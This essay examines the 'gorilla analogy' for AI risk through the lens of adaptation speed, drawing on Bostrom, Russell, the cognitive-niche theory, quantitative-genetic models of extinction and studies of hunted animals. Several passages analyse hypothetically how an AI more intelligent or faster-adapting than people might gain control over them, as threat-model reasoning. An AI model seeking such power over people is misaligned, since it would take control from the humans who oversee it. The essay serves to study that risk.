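# Speed of adaptation in analogies between humans, animals and AI

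## The gorilla analogy and the claim that adaptation speed explains it

The gorilla analogy is an argument about what could happen if people build artificial intelligence (AI) more intelligent than themselves. Humans have far more control over whether gorillas survive than gorillas do, and the usual explanation is that humans are more intelligent. If that explanation is right, a machine more intelligent than humans might gain the same power over humans.

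One reading of the analogy emphasizes how fast each side can adapt. Adaptation here means any change in a population, society or system that helps it do better against a new challenge, whether through genes, learning, technology or rules. Adaptation speed is the amount of such useful change per unit of calendar time. People can devise a weapon, a vaccine or a law within a few years, while other species adapt to most new threats through genetic change over many generations, if they adapt at all. On this reading, gorillas lost control of their future because they could not keep up with people, and the key question about AI is whether people could keep up with it.

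### The argument in Bostrom and Russell

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the best-known version of the gorilla analogy in a few lines of the preface to *Superintelligence* (2014). Other animals are stronger and have better claws, but Bostrom attributes humanity's dominant position to the abilities of its cleverer brains. A modest lead in general intelligence allowed humans to develop language, technology and complex societies, and the lead grew as each generation built on the work of the one before. A machine with more general intelligence than humans could also become very powerful, and the fate of humans would then depend on the machine, as the fate of gorillas now depends on humans.

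In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses "the gorilla problem" to mean the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines. Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and gorillas now have little future beyond what humans allow them. Russell is as definite as Bostrom that intelligence is the cause, and describes everything civilisation has to offer as the product of human intelligence.

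Written out as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. Humans have more control over the fate of gorillas than gorillas have.
2. Humans have this control because they are more intelligent than gorillas.
3. People may one day build machines that are more intelligent than humans.
4. Greater intelligence would give those machines the kind of control over humans that it gave humans over gorillas.
5. So the fate of humans could come to depend on what the machines do.

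The gorilla analogy depends on the claim that humans have control *because* they are more intelligent. If something else gives them control, a very intelligent machine without that other thing might have no such power, and a less intelligent machine with it might.

The claim that intelligence explains human control is more informative under some definitions of "intelligence" than others. Russell counts people as intelligent to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives. This makes the claim nearly true by definition, since anything that helps people achieve their objectives, including fast adaptation, counts as intelligence. Bostrom defines general intelligence more narrowly, as common sense plus an effective ability to learn, reason and plan across many domains. His definition is more useful here because a creature could have plenty of general intelligence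 and still lack power, so the claim could turn out to be false.

Some writers on AI risk doubt the causal step. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) allows that intelligence may not be the best explanation of human control over other species, even taking accumulated culture and technology into account, and notes that this control has limits. Carlsmith adds that chimpanzees did not deliberately steer human evolution, whereas people can shape much of the process of building AI. This difference is a reason to hope that machines would not use power against people, but it doesn't explain where that power would come from.

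### Why one pair of species cannot settle the cause

Suppose a street has two cafés, one always full and the other nearly empty. The owner of the full café credits its coffee, which is better. But the full café is also the only one next to the station. Its location is a hidden variable, an unmentioned factor that varies along with the named cause and may produce the effect. Comparing these two cafés can't show whether the coffee or the location draws the customers. We would also need to look at a café with bad coffee beside a station, or one with good coffee far from a station.

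Humans and gorillas differ in far more ways than the two cafés do. Tooby and DeVore (1987), in *The Reconstruction of Hominid Behavioral Evolution Through Strategic Modeling*, list fifteen features of human life with no real parallel in other animals, including causal reasoning, language, large-scale tool-making, cultural transmission, control of fire, and large structured coalitions that go to war. They add six more that separate humans from apes but occur elsewhere in nature, such as walking on two legs.

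Six differences matter most for the gorilla analogy: intelligence, language, cumulative culture, numbers, coordination and adaptation speed. Each of the five besides intelligence could also plausibly explain why humans have control. Language lets a person use what others have seen and worked out. Cumulative culture, the learned knowledge that people pass on and improve until no individual could have invented it alone, produces things like rifles and logging roads. Numbers matter because, as Bostrom remarks, more people have more ideas, and ideas spread more readily where people live close together. Coordination lets thousands of people clear a forest that no one could clear alone. Adaptation speed lets people change their methods many times before natural selection has much altered gorillas. All six favour humans, so the comparison can't show which one, or which combination, is decisive.

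Bostrom's account of human history gives some reason to take the rival explanations seriously. In early prehistory, by his figures, it took about a million years for human productive capacity to grow enough to support another million people at subsistence level. By 5000 BC the same growth took two centuries, and today it takes about ninety minutes. Much of this speedup comes from size, because a bigger economy adds more in an hour. But Bostrom also gives the economist Robin Hanson's estimates of doubling times, which remove that effect and still show a steep acceleration, from 224,000 years for hunter-gatherers to 909 years for farming societies and 6.3 years for industrial ones. Economic growth is a rough stand-in for adaptation speed. Still, growth became 144 times faster between farming and industrial societies, and nobody supposes that brains improved that much, so most of that jump must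 have come from something other than individual intelligence.

Bostrom could reply that the change in the brain came first and made everything else possible. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2010) gives a more complicated account in *The cognitive niche*. Technical know-how, language and cooperation among non-relatives are all unusually developed in humans, and Pinker thinks this is no coincidence, because each makes the other two more valuable. For example, know-how is more useful to someone who can trade it, and language is more useful to people who have know-how to talk about. When asking why human ancestors took this path, Pinker also concedes that humans are too unusual for statistical tests across species. This makes it hard to identify the cause of human dominance, because the differences may have developed together by reinforcing one another, and only in one species did they all do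 so.

### The cognitive niche

The scientific source for the claim about adaptation speed is the same paper by Tooby and DeVore, which introduced the idea of the cognitive niche. They start from the fact that nearly everything an animal eats is part of some other organism, and that being eaten is usually bad for that organism. Prey animals therefore evolve speed, armour or burrows, and plants evolve poisons. The animals that eat them evolve ways past these defences. Since genes build the defences, an individual cannot redesign them during its life. This does little harm as long as the attackers are evolving too, because both sides then change only over generations.

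Humans upset the balance because a hunter can form a mental model of the situation, work out which actions would lead to a meal, and carry out a sequence of actions that the prey's ancestors never faced. Tooby and DeVore call these "surprise" attacks, and they call living by them the cognitive niche. This way of living opened up thousands of new foods, from bone marrow to plants that are poisonous until cooked. They also hold it responsible for the extinctions that followed humans into new habitats, since people found ways past genetically fixed defences so rapidly. Pinker writes that humans develop their attacks "in real time", while other organisms can defend themselves "only in evolutionary time".

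Pinker illustrates this with an armadillo hunt from the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's work on the Yanomamö. The armadillo protects itself by living in a burrow several feet down with more than one entrance. The hunters recognise an occupied burrow by the insects hovering at its mouth. They burn crust from old termite nests to fill it with smoke, see where else the smoke comes out, and block those holes with dirt. Then they listen at the ground and dig. Once, after they had dug several holes and found nothing, one man tied a knot in a vine, pushed it down the tunnel and twirled it so that the others could hear where the knot was. They dug at that spot and found the animal on the first attempt.

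The cycle time, meaning the time from meeting a challenge to using a tested response, was shorter than one hunt. Armadillos could evolve an answer to the vine only over many generations, if at all. But even in this example, the men combined reasoning with cooperation and speech, and Pinker notes that they had inherited some of their techniques and improvised others.

Tooby and DeVore make two further points that complicate any account based on speed alone. One is that evolved attacks have to develop through small steps, each of which must already benefit the attacker. Planning doesn't have this restriction. People build traps even though half a trap catches nothing, because they can foresee the finished one. This is a difference in reach, the range of responses that a way of adapting can produce given any amount of time. Gorillas might never evolve a defense against rifles, even in a hundred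 million years, in which case slow adaptation would not explain their vulnerability.

Flexible behaviour is also not enough. An animal in a new situation could do countless things, nearly all of them useless, so one that only varied its behaviour quickly would mostly fail more quickly. People do better because they use mental models to rule out most of the bad options before trying them. Adaptation speed therefore has to count only useful change, and it is hard to separate from intelligence.

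### Speed as a rival to intelligence, or as its means

Tooby and DeVore, like Pinker, treat reasoning as the cause of human success and speed as the means by which it has that effect. This makes speed a possible mediator, a step through which a cause has its effect. If the full café's better coffee earned it a glowing review, and the review brought in the customers, then the coffee and the review would both explain the crowd.

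A defender of the gorilla analogy can therefore grant that speed decided the contest with gorillas and still claim that intelligence gave humans control, because intelligence produced the speed. Anyone who offers speed as the hidden variable that overturns the analogy also has to show that speed has sources other than intelligence. It may well have them, just as the café could have got its review because the owner's cousin edits the local paper. A society might adapt quickly because it has many inventors, writing, or good ways of spreading what works. Anthropologists who stress culture reply to Pinker that people inherit far more of their techniques than they reason out. To the extent that they are right, speed competes with individual intelligence as an explanation. Intelligence might also give control without speed, for instance through a plan so good that the other side never gets another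 chance to act.

If intelligence gives control mainly by speeding up adaptation, then a highly intelligent AI system that must wait for human approval before every action may gain little power from its intelligence. A large number of fast systems might also gain control without any of them being smarter than a person, if speed can come from sources other than intelligence.

To compare speeds at all, one has to say how each party adapts. A channel is a route by which adaptation happens, and five of them matter here:

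- Genes: variants that help their carriers survive and reproduce become more common over generations. This channel is open to every species.
- Individual learning: an animal changes its own behaviour in the light of experience. The change can take minutes, but it dies with the animal unless others copy it.
- Culture and technology: people pass on what they have learned and improve it. Pinker's example is the Inuit, who may owe something to inherited changes in body shape but owe much more to parkas, kayaks and harpoons.
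- Institutions: laws, agencies, treaties and organisations change what large numbers of people do together. They can move a whole society, provided that enough people first agree on the change.
- The updating of an AI system: developers train a new version, or alter the instructions, memory or tools of an existing one. They can then copy the improvement to every machine that runs the system.

The channels differ in reach as well as in cycle time. How fast a party adapts also depends on the challenge, because a channel that works quickly against one threat may be useless against another.

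### The analogy in 2026

The gorilla analogy is still common in public discussion of AI. Russell explained the gorilla problem in *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Diary Of A CEO. In *How to Avoid the Fate of the Gorilla* (November 2026), the blogger Rupert Cocke used the comparison to argue for regulating the most advanced AI models and slowing their development. Cocke writes that gorillas would stand no chance against human intelligence and the human ability to coordinate. He treats coordination as a separate cause alongside intelligence, whereas Bostrom had treated complex social organisation as a product of intelligence.

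In *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, the writer Mike Brock (2026) complained in September that the analogy depicts people as helpless but leaves out which capacities would put them in that position. He thinks a proper argument would identify what the machine can accomplish and then explain how that would give it power over people who may oppose it. This is a good objection to the analogy on its own, but it is fairer to podcast versions than to Bostrom's book, which has a chapter on strategically useful skills and a scenario for an AI takeover. Brock is more sympathetic to the AI researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. That definition is close to speed of adaptation, though it concerns how well a system uses its experience rather than how much time it takes.

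Tooby and DeVore had made a similar complaint about their own field. Researchers kept choosing a living animal, first the baboon and later the chimpanzee, as a stand-in for early human ancestors, without a theory of which resemblances mattered. Tooby and DeVore compared this to working out what an unknown Earth is like by debating whether it resembles Mars or Jupiter. Newton did better by using the planets as data to find laws relating properties such as mass, distance and orbit, then applying those laws to each case. In the gorilla analogy, the relationship between humans and gorillas likewise stands in for the one between AI and humans, where a general rule covering both is needed.

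The speed reading offers such a rule, which is that the party that adapts faster gains control over the slower one. This meets Brock's demand at least in outline, because it names a capacity and explains how that capacity leads to power. The faster side has its next move ready before the slower side has answered the last one. Evidence could also show that the rule is false. Does relative speed explain the human-gorilla case, and how fast do humans adapt compared with an AI?

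## How adaptation speed is measured, and what happens when one side is faster

Evolutionary biologists have two standard units for how fast a trait changes, and a mathematical model of what happens to a population whose surroundings change faster than it can adapt. The units and the model are both useful for the gorilla analogy, although the model leaves out much of what makes people dangerous to gorillas.

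### Darwins and haldanes

The darwin is a unit of proportional change per million years. If the average of a trait goes from x₁ to x₂ over a period of t million years, then

rate in darwins = (ln x₂ − ln x₁) / t

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the average beak in a population of birds grows from 20.0 to 20.4 millimetres in 50 years. The logarithms differ by 0.0198, and 50 years is 0.00005 million years, so the rate is about 396 darwins. A 2% change in the length of a whale's jaw over the same period would give the same figure.

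The haldane compares the change with the variation among individuals, and counts time in generations:

rate in haldanes = (ln x₂ − ln x₁) / (s × g)

Here g is the number of generations and s is the standard deviation of the logarithms of the measurements, roughly the typical distance between an individual and the average. If s is 0.05, the beaks have changed by about 0.4 standard deviations. At five years per generation, the change took ten generations, so the rate is 0.04 haldanes.

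The formula needs a single s, pooled from both dates. Geiger, Sanchez-Villagra and Lindholm (2023) revised their results on house mice in *Correction* because they had divided each average by its own standard deviation. That makes a change in spread look like a change in the average. If the average beak stayed at 20 millimetres while s rose from 0.05 to 0.06, the faulty method would show a fall of ten standard deviations.

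The darwin is easier to use for comparisons that include technology. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, chose it because archaeologists often leave out standard deviations and because it is unclear how long a generation of pots or arrowheads lasts.

Neither unit shows whether a change was beneficial. Traits also drift at random because some individuals happen to leave more offspring than others. Kopp and Matuszewski (2013), in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, calculate that drift alone can produce about 0.025 haldanes from one generation to the next in a population of 1,000. Fast change can even be a sign that much of a population is dying. Kopp and Matuszewski mention a group of Darwin's finches whose average beak size increased by 0.66 standard deviations during a drought that killed 85% of the birds.

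### Why short measurements look fast

Rates measured over short periods tend to be much higher than rates measured over long ones. In Perreault's fit to 503 animal rates, the typical rate is 14,707 darwins over one year but about 61 darwins over a thousand years. The thousand-year rate is 240 times lower but amounts to more total change, about 6% compared with 1.5%.

This happens partly because changes in traits can reverse. A beak that grows in dry years and shrinks in wet ones can change quickly every year and still end the century at its original size. Bodies can also change only so far before they stop working well, while the period of measurement can grow without limit.

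Measurement error has a similar effect, and O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024) argue in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates* that it accounts for the pattern. The same error produces a higher rate when it is divided by a shorter time. When they randomised the amounts of change in their data, they got the same kind of curve. According to Kopp and Matuszewski's review, two samples of 100 animals from a population that has not evolved will differ by 0.113 standard deviations on average. A biologist who took the samples one generation apart would report a rate of 0.113 haldanes, and one who took them 100 generations apart would report 0.001.

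Researchers disagree about how much of the fast short-term change is real. Whichever explanation is right, it is a mistake to compare a rate measured over one year with a rate measured over a thousand. To correct for this, Perreault plotted rates against intervals on logarithmic scales, fit a line for each group, and compared the lines at the same interval. Comparing three months of AI progress with thirty years of legal reform would need a similar correction.

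### A population chasing a moving target

A rate of adaptation is fast or slow only relative to what a population has to cope with. Lynch and Lande (1993) made this precise with a model that Bürger and Lynch extended in 1995. If the climate warms steadily, for example, the best date for a bird to lay its eggs gets earlier each generation, and the model can be used to calculate how fast that date can move before the birds die out.

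The model uses four quantities, with the trait measured in standard deviations of the population:

- k is the distance that the best trait value moves each generation.
- σg² is the heritable variance, the part of the variation among individuals that their offspring can inherit. In these units it lies between 0 and 1.
- Vs measures how weakly selection acts. If Vs is large, individuals far from the best value survive almost as well as those close to it.
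- r is the growth per generation of a population whose average sits at the best value.

Individuals nearer to the best value leave more offspring, so the population's average moves towards it. Bürger and Krall (2004), in *Quantitative-Genetic Models and Changing Environments*, show that the population closes a fraction σg²/(σg² + Vs) of the gap between its average and the best value each generation. When Vs is much larger than σg², this is close to σg²/Vs. With σg² = 0.4 and Vs = 20, the population closes about 2% of the gap per generation.

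At first the gap is small, so the population barely responds and falls behind. But 2% of a wider gap is a bigger step, and eventually the step is as large as k. From then on the population keeps pace with the best value at a constant distance behind it. Setting gap × σg²/Vs equal to k gives

steady lag = k·Vs/σg²

This lag costs the population offspring. Survival falls away from the best value along a bell curve, so growth falls with the square of the lag:

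growth per generation = r − lag²/(2Vs)

A population can maintain its numbers only if this is not negative. Putting the steady lag into the equation, setting growth to zero and solving for k gives the critical rate, the fastest change that the population can track without shrinking to extinction:

critical rate = σg²·√(2r/Vs)

Bürger and Krall give the same formula but replace r with the logarithm of the number of offspring. In their review, Kopp and Matuszewski also give a critical rate proportional to the heritable variance and to the square root of maximum growth.

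Because a population's growth falls with the square of its lag, the loss is small at first and steepens as the lag increases. A population tracking change at half its critical rate loses only a quarter of its potential growth. Above the critical rate, the lag keeps widening until deaths outnumber births. The shrinking population then loses heritable variation, which slows its adaptation further. Kopp and Matuszewski point out that the decline usually starts because all members of the population are doing badly, including the best adapted, rather than because the population lacks variation.

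The formula also implies that weaker selection lowers the critical rate if heritable variance stays the same. A harsher environment kills more of the badly adapted individuals, which keeps the population close to its target. In a more lenient environment, the population falls far behind the target before selection becomes strong enough for it to keep pace.

### A slow breeder and an insect

Consider two imaginary species that both have σg² = 0.4 and Vs = 20. These numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real animal.

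One example is a slow-breeding population with 20-year generations that can grow by 3% a year. That generation time is about right for a great ape, since *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* gives a range of 19 to 29 years for great apes and humans. Growth of 3% a year makes r about 0.6 per generation, so the critical rate is 0.4 × √(1.2/20), or 0.098 standard deviations per generation. That is about 0.005 standard deviations a year, or one standard deviation in some 200 years.

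The other species is an insect with ten generations a year and r = 1. Its critical rate is 0.4 × √(2/20), or 0.126 standard deviations per generation. That is about 1.3 standard deviations a year, roughly 260 times the slow breeder's rate. Almost all of the difference comes from generation time, because the insect can track only about 1.3 times as much change per generation as the slow breeder.

Chevin, Lande and Mace (2010), in *Adaptation, Plasticity, and Extinction in a Changing Environment*, expect the same pattern across real species. Species with longer generations should generally tolerate less environmental change per year, because population growth per generation is of the same order of magnitude in many kinds of organism.

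The estimate of 200 years for the slow breeder may be too low. Kopp and Matuszewski think that populations can rarely sustain genetic change of more than 10% of a standard deviation per generation. Pagel, Gardner and Meade (2025), in *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change*, give a lower figure. They simulated 120,000 populations, taking most of their characteristics from surveys of natural populations, and about 5% survived 240,000 generations of steady change. The typical survivor changed by 3% of a standard deviation per generation, or about 2% after a correction for the survivors' unusually large supply of new mutations. A quarter of the survivors managed more than 6%. The printed formula for the critical rate lacks the 2 under the root. If they used it in that form, their theoretical estimate of 2.2% is about 30% too low,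 though the simulated rates would be unaffected. Their overall range is 2 to 4%. At those rates, a species with 20-year generations would need 500 to 1,000 years to change by one standard deviation.

### Learning and numbers change the limit

Chevin and colleagues added plasticity to the model, meaning changes that the environment causes directly in an individual, such as laying eggs earlier in a warm spring. If plasticity covers nine-tenths of the required change, genetic change has to cover only a tenth, and the population can tolerate environmental change ten times as fast, provided that plasticity itself does not reduce survival or reproduction.

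The effect could be large in real animals. Pagel and colleagues cite an estimate that great tits could cope with almost 0.5°C of warming a year with plasticity, compared with 0.028°C without it. They are wary of the higher figure because it assumes that the birds would keep responding in the same way under extreme conditions. Still, a fast way of adapting can clearly protect a species whose genes change slowly. Learning can also keep a population alive long enough for useful genes to spread, which biologists call the Baldwin effect.

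Population size also matters, although it is not in the formula for the critical rate. Steady change makes rare gene variants more common, which can raise heritable variance up to fourfold in populations with more than about 5,000 breeding individuals. According to Kopp and Matuszewski, the variance increases little in populations with fewer than 200 or 300. Since the critical rate is proportional to heritable variance, a large population may be able to keep up with change that is several times faster than a small one could.

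Hall, Forien and colleagues (2026) found in *Failure of the fittest* that population size also affects whether organisms that reproduce without sex survive environmental change. All members of such a population eventually descend from its best-adapted individuals. When the environment changes too fast, no individual has the best trait any more, and the population collapses at rates of change that earlier models treated as safe. The population size needed to avoid this rises exponentially with the speed of change. Population size and adaptation speed are therefore not fully separate explanations for human dominance, because larger populations can adapt faster.

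### Why the model does not cover rifles

The moving-optimum model assumes that small changes help. A bird that lays a day earlier does slightly better, and its descendants can improve on that. But suppose a gorilla would need a hide ten times as thick to stop a bullet. A hide 5% thicker would stop no more bullets than an ordinary one, so selection would not favour it, and the population would make no progress towards a bulletproof hide, however much its members varied.

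The model could still describe how gorillas evolve to avoid hunters, because a slightly warier gorilla might be shot slightly less often. Being warier might help gorillas survive, but it would not give them any power over people.

Rifles also arrive suddenly. After a sudden change, a population usually declines at first. If adaptation reverses the decline before the population dies out, biologists call it evolutionary rescue. Rescue is possible only if the population starts out large and is not too badly adapted to the new conditions, and it is often unlikely. DeLong, Forbes and colleagues (2016), in *How fast is fast?*, found that traits change on average only about a quarter as fast as population sizes do.

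In *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue*, Orr and Unckless (2014) study rescue by a single gene. A helpful variant must either already exist in a few individuals or appear by mutation before the population dies out. If no mutation would help, the chance of rescue in such a model is zero.

### Cycle time, gain, reach and foresight

The rifle case shows that a single number for adaptation speed can hide the reason why one side loses. It is better to look separately at cycle time (how long a tested response takes), reach (which responses are possible at all) and two further properties:

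- Gain per cycle is how much better the party does after each round of adaptation.
- Foresight is the ability to anticipate a challenge, or to judge a response before trying it.

Adaptation speed is the gain per cycle divided by the time each cycle takes, as long as a useful response is within reach. An insect and a slow-breeding animal differ mainly in cycle time, whereas a gorilla facing a rifle has no useful response within reach.

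Foresight also changes the moving-optimum model. An evolving population always lags behind the optimum because selection responds only to a gap that already exists. Someone who can predict where the optimum is going can aim ahead of it and may have no lag at all. For example, people can build a flood barrier before a flood, though a bad prediction may lead them to build it in the wrong place.

In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett ranked creatures by how they generate and test their responses. Darwinian creatures have fixed behaviour. If a poisonous berry spreads into their forest, those that happen to dislike it leave more offspring, and after many generations most of the population avoids it. Their cycle time is a generation, and creatures die when their behaviour fails.

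Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try things and repeat what works. If one eats a berry and feels ill, it leaves the rest alone. Learning this way takes hours instead of generations, but it fails if the first berry is deadly.

Popperian creatures can test an action in their heads before taking it. For example, one might notice a dead bird under the bush and decide not to eat from it. Dennett named them after the philosopher Karl Popper, who said that foresight allows our hypotheses to die in our place. Mental tests are quick and take little effort, but they can give the wrong answer if the creature's picture of the world is wrong.

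Gregorian creatures also use mental tools that others made. They have a word for poison, a drawing of the plant, and perhaps a recipe that makes the berry safe. Dennett named them after Richard Gregory, a psychologist who stressed that tools make their users more intelligent. A Gregorian creature can start from a response that someone else has tested, which shortens its cycle time and extends its reach.

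In *Kinds of Minds* (1996), Dennett counted mammals, birds, reptiles and fish as Popperian, meaning capable of foresight, to some degree. On his scheme, the biggest difference between people and gorillas is in the inherited tools. Tooby and DeVore put more weight on people's ability to reason out a new attack. On both views, humans have a shorter cycle time and greater reach than gorillas, but the views differ on how much of this comes from individual intelligence.

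### When both sides adapt

In the moving-optimum model, outside factors set how fast the target moves, but in a contest, each side's adaptation moves the target for the other. When predators evolve to run faster, their prey need to run faster too, and faster prey in turn put pressure on the predators.

The result depends on how fast one side changes the other's situation and how fast the other can follow. Suppose the slow breeder from the earlier example faces an attacker that moves the breeder's target by 0.003 standard deviations a year. The breeder can track 0.005 a year, so it survives with a steady lag, even if the attacker could adapt much faster. If the attacker moves the target by 0.05 a year, the breeder dies out. A slow-breeding attacker would struggle to sustain that rate because its own genetic change is limited in the same way, but attackers that improve their methods by learning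 don't have this limit.

The speed reading's rule that the faster-adapting side gains control over the slower one is therefore too simple. The insect adapts 260 times faster than the slow breeder but gains no power over it, because the insect's evolution need not affect the larger animal much. Speed becomes dangerous when one side changes the other's situation faster than the other can adapt. This can happen without a contest. For example, people who clear a forest for farmland change the conditions gorillas must adapt to without trying to outdo them.

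The model is also about survival, whereas the gorilla analogy is about control. A species that fails to adapt can still survive if people protect it, but its fate then depends on people, as the analogy describes. A species that adapts well enough to survive, as many rats and weeds do, may also have no control over people.

### A head start and a faster rate

A party may be winning because it adapts faster or because it started ahead. Suppose a walker is 10 kilometres ahead of a cyclist. The walker moves at 5 kilometres an hour and the cyclist at 15, so the cyclist catches up in an hour, and the walker wins any race that ends before then. In general, the time to catch up is the lead divided by the difference in speed.

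A growing gap between two societies does not prove that the leader is adapting faster in proportion to what it already has, because the gap also grows when both improve at the same percentage rate. Suppose two societies both improve their technology by 5% a year, one starting at a level of 100 and the other at 200. After 14 years they are at about 200 and 400. The gap has doubled from 100 to about 200, but their rates in darwins are the same, and the weaker society is still 14 years behind.

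A head start can also give a slow party time. In the moving-optimum model, a population that begins well adapted does not start to shrink as soon as change exceeds the critical rate. If it closes a fraction f of the gap each generation, and the target moves at k against a critical rate of c, then the number of generations before it starts to shrink is about

−(1/f) × ln(1 − c/k)

For the slow breeder, f is 0.02. At twice its critical rate of change, it has about 35 generations, or 700 years, before it starts to decline. At ten times the critical rate it has about a century, and at a hundred times about ten years. Bürger and Krall note that the decline itself is usually much shorter than this wait.

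Humans adapt faster than gorillas and already have more power, which makes it hard to tell how much each advantage matters. If people had stopped inventing things in 1950, they would still have rifles, chainsaws and roads, and gorillas would still be at their mercy. Past adaptation built the human lead, but people may not need to keep adapting quickly to hold it. An AI that adapted faster than people would start from behind, because people already have the factories, the armies and the legal authority. It would have to catch up before it could take control, unless people gave it those things.

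## How animals adapt to people: genes, learning and tradition

Some hunted populations have changed visibly within a few decades, and whales, moose and bears have changed their behaviour much faster than that. These cases don't fit very well with the speed reading of these analogies, which contrasts people, who change their methods within years, with other species, which mostly have to wait for natural selection. So it matters how fast these responses are and how much protection they give.

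### Rapid change in hunted and fished populations

Darimont, Carlson and colleagues (2009), in *Human predators outpace other agents of trait change in the wild*, compared rates of trait change in 40 systems where people hunt, fish or gather wild species, 20 under natural pressures, and 25 that people disturbed in other ways. Traits changed more than 300% faster under harvesting than under natural pressures, and 50% faster than under other human disturbance. In the harvested populations, traits related to size shrank by almost 20% on average, and life-history traits, such as the age at which animals first breed, shifted by nearly 25%. Darimont and colleagues think harvested populations change faster because people, unlike most predators, often take a large share of a population and target large adults of breeding age.

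The comparison does not show that genes changed, as Pelletier and Coltman point out in *Will human influences on evolutionary dynamics in the wild pervade the Anthropocene?* (2018). A fleet that removes the biggest fish lowers the average size at once, without any evolution. The remaining fish may also have more to eat and so mature earlier, which would be plasticity.

Later databases are much larger. *The pace of modern life, revisited* (Sanderson and colleagues, 2022) added 5,675 estimates to an existing collection, for a total of 7,338. Harvested populations still changed faster than populations facing other disturbances, but the overall difference between disturbed and natural populations was small. *PROCEED v6.1* (Gorné, Hendry and colleagues, 2025) has since expanded the database to 9,263 records from 428 species. Only 686 are for mammals, so averages from the database mainly describe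 fish, plants and birds.

### How much of the change is genetic

Most studies of changing traits can't separate genes from plasticity. Pelletier and Coltman cite an analysis of how cities affect wildlife, in which only 32% of more than 1,600 series of measurements included any information about a genetic basis. The balance between the two also seems to depend on the threat. Among studies that documented change in response to pollution, 56% had evidence that the change was partly genetic. This may be because the animals' ancestors never encountered the chemicals, so the animals had no plastic response to them. With climate change, plasticity generally contributes more than genes.

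Pagel and colleagues analysed records from 37 wild populations. In 25 of them, all birds, events such as egg-laying had moved earlier as the climate warmed. The typical shift was 0.022 standard deviations a year, or roughly 0.04 to 0.09 per generation. If that change is genetic, the birds are evolving about as fast as most populations can sustain and may be at risk, but if much of it is plasticity, they may be further from that limit.

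Fisheries allow a rough estimate of how much of the change in animals is genetic. In *How fast is fisheries-induced evolution?* (2013), Audzijonyte, Kuparinen and Fulton compared evolutionary models with observations of wild fish. When fishing removed about 40 to 60% of the fish each year, the models predicted that traits such as age and size at maturity would evolve by an average of 0.25% a year. In wild stocks, such traits changed by an average of 1.10% a year. If the models are right, evolution explains about a quarter of the observed change. The observed average is probably too high, though, because the analysis left out cases of no change, which researchers are also less likely to publish.

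DNA evidence from cod also suggests caution. Pinsky and colleagues (2021), in *Genomic stability through time despite decades of exploitation in cod on both sides of the Atlantic*, sequenced cod caught in Canadian and Norwegian waters before and after decades of intensive fishing. Cod had begun to mature younger over that time, but no part of the genome showed a distinct sign of strong selection. Small changes in many genes, which are much harder to detect, could still have contributed.

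The palaeontologist Philip Gingerich thinks biologists have underestimated how fast evolution is. For *Phenotypic Change Documented in Field Studies*, a chapter of his book *Rates of Evolution* (2019), he collected 814 rates of change from one generation to the next and found a median of 0.15 standard deviations. He concludes in the book that Darwin was wrong to call evolution slow, because rates look slow only when researchers average them over thousands of generations or more.

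That is true of single steps, but these rates fall steeply over longer periods. Gingerich counts change as rapid if it lies above a line fitted to the field data, and a population exactly on that line would move 0.16 standard deviations in one generation but only 0.44 in a hundred. A high rate alone also doesn't prove that genes changed. Gingerich found that the recent growth in human height falls within the same range of rates, and people grew taller largely because they had better food and less disease.

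### Horn size in bighorn sheep

The best-studied case of genetic change in a hunted land mammal comes from the bighorn sheep of Ram Mountain in Alberta, Canada, which biologists have followed individually since 1972. Until 1996, hunters could shoot any ram whose horns had reached four-fifths of a full curl, and they killed about 40% of these rams each season. Long horns help a ram win fights over mates, but mostly after the age of seven. Rams with fast-growing horns were usually legal targets by the age of four to six, so hunters shot many of them before they had fathered many lambs. This left more of the breeding to rams with short horns.

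Between 1973 and 1996, average horn length fell by nearly 30%. Crowding caused some of this decline, because the flock doubled in size and sheep grow shorter horns when food is scarce. In *Intense selective hunting leads to artificial evolution in horn size*, Pigeon, Festa-Bianchet and colleagues (2016) used a family tree of the flock and measurements of about a thousand sheep to separate genetic change from the effects of crowding. Similar horns among relatives are evidence of inheritance if some of those relatives grew up in good years and others in bad ones. They estimated that the genetic contribution to horn length fell by about 0.12 centimetres a year. Pelletier and Coltman put the total fall in that contribution at 2.6 centimetres.

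A generation of rams lasts 7.3 years, so the change took 3.3 generations. Based on the variation that Pigeon and colleagues report, the rate was about 0.12 standard deviations per generation. That is slightly above the 0.1 that Kopp and Matuszewski think populations can rarely sustain for long.

The finding has been disputed. Critics said that a 2003 analysis of the same flock allowed too little for the environment and for chance. Pigeon and colleagues, one of whom led that analysis, repeated it with nine more years of data and with methods that addressed the criticisms. They put the probability that chance alone produced the genetic decline at 9.9%, so hunting is the likely but not certain cause. Two other observations support this explanation. The thickness of females' horns, which has little genetic connection to the length of males' horns, did not decline. Rams' horns also did not shrink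 across the border in British Columbia, where stricter rules on which rams can be hunted protect more of them.

In 1996 Alberta raised the minimum horn size to a full curl, and the average kill on Ram Mountain fell from 2.26 rams a year to 0.27. The genetic decline stopped, but sheep born over the next fifteen years showed no clear genetic recovery. Their horns did regain about 13% in length, perhaps because the flock was smaller and each sheep had more to eat. Evolving in response to hunting had left the rams with shorter horns to fight with, and natural selection for long horns seems to be much weaker than hunters' selection against them.

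### Tuskless elephants

During Mozambique's civil war, from 1977 to 1992, armed groups killed most of the elephants in Gorongosa National Park, largely for ivory. Campbell-Staton and colleagues (2021), in *Ivory poaching and the rapid evolution of tusklessness in African elephants*, used old film footage and later surveys to trace how the population changed. It fell from about 2,500 in the early 1970s to about 240 in 2000, while the share of females without tusks rose from 18.5% to 51%. The researchers estimated that tuskless females were about five times as likely to survive as females with tusks.

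This is extremely fast for an animal that lives as long as an elephant. It was possible because the useful variant was already common before the war, and the poachers killed most of the females without it.

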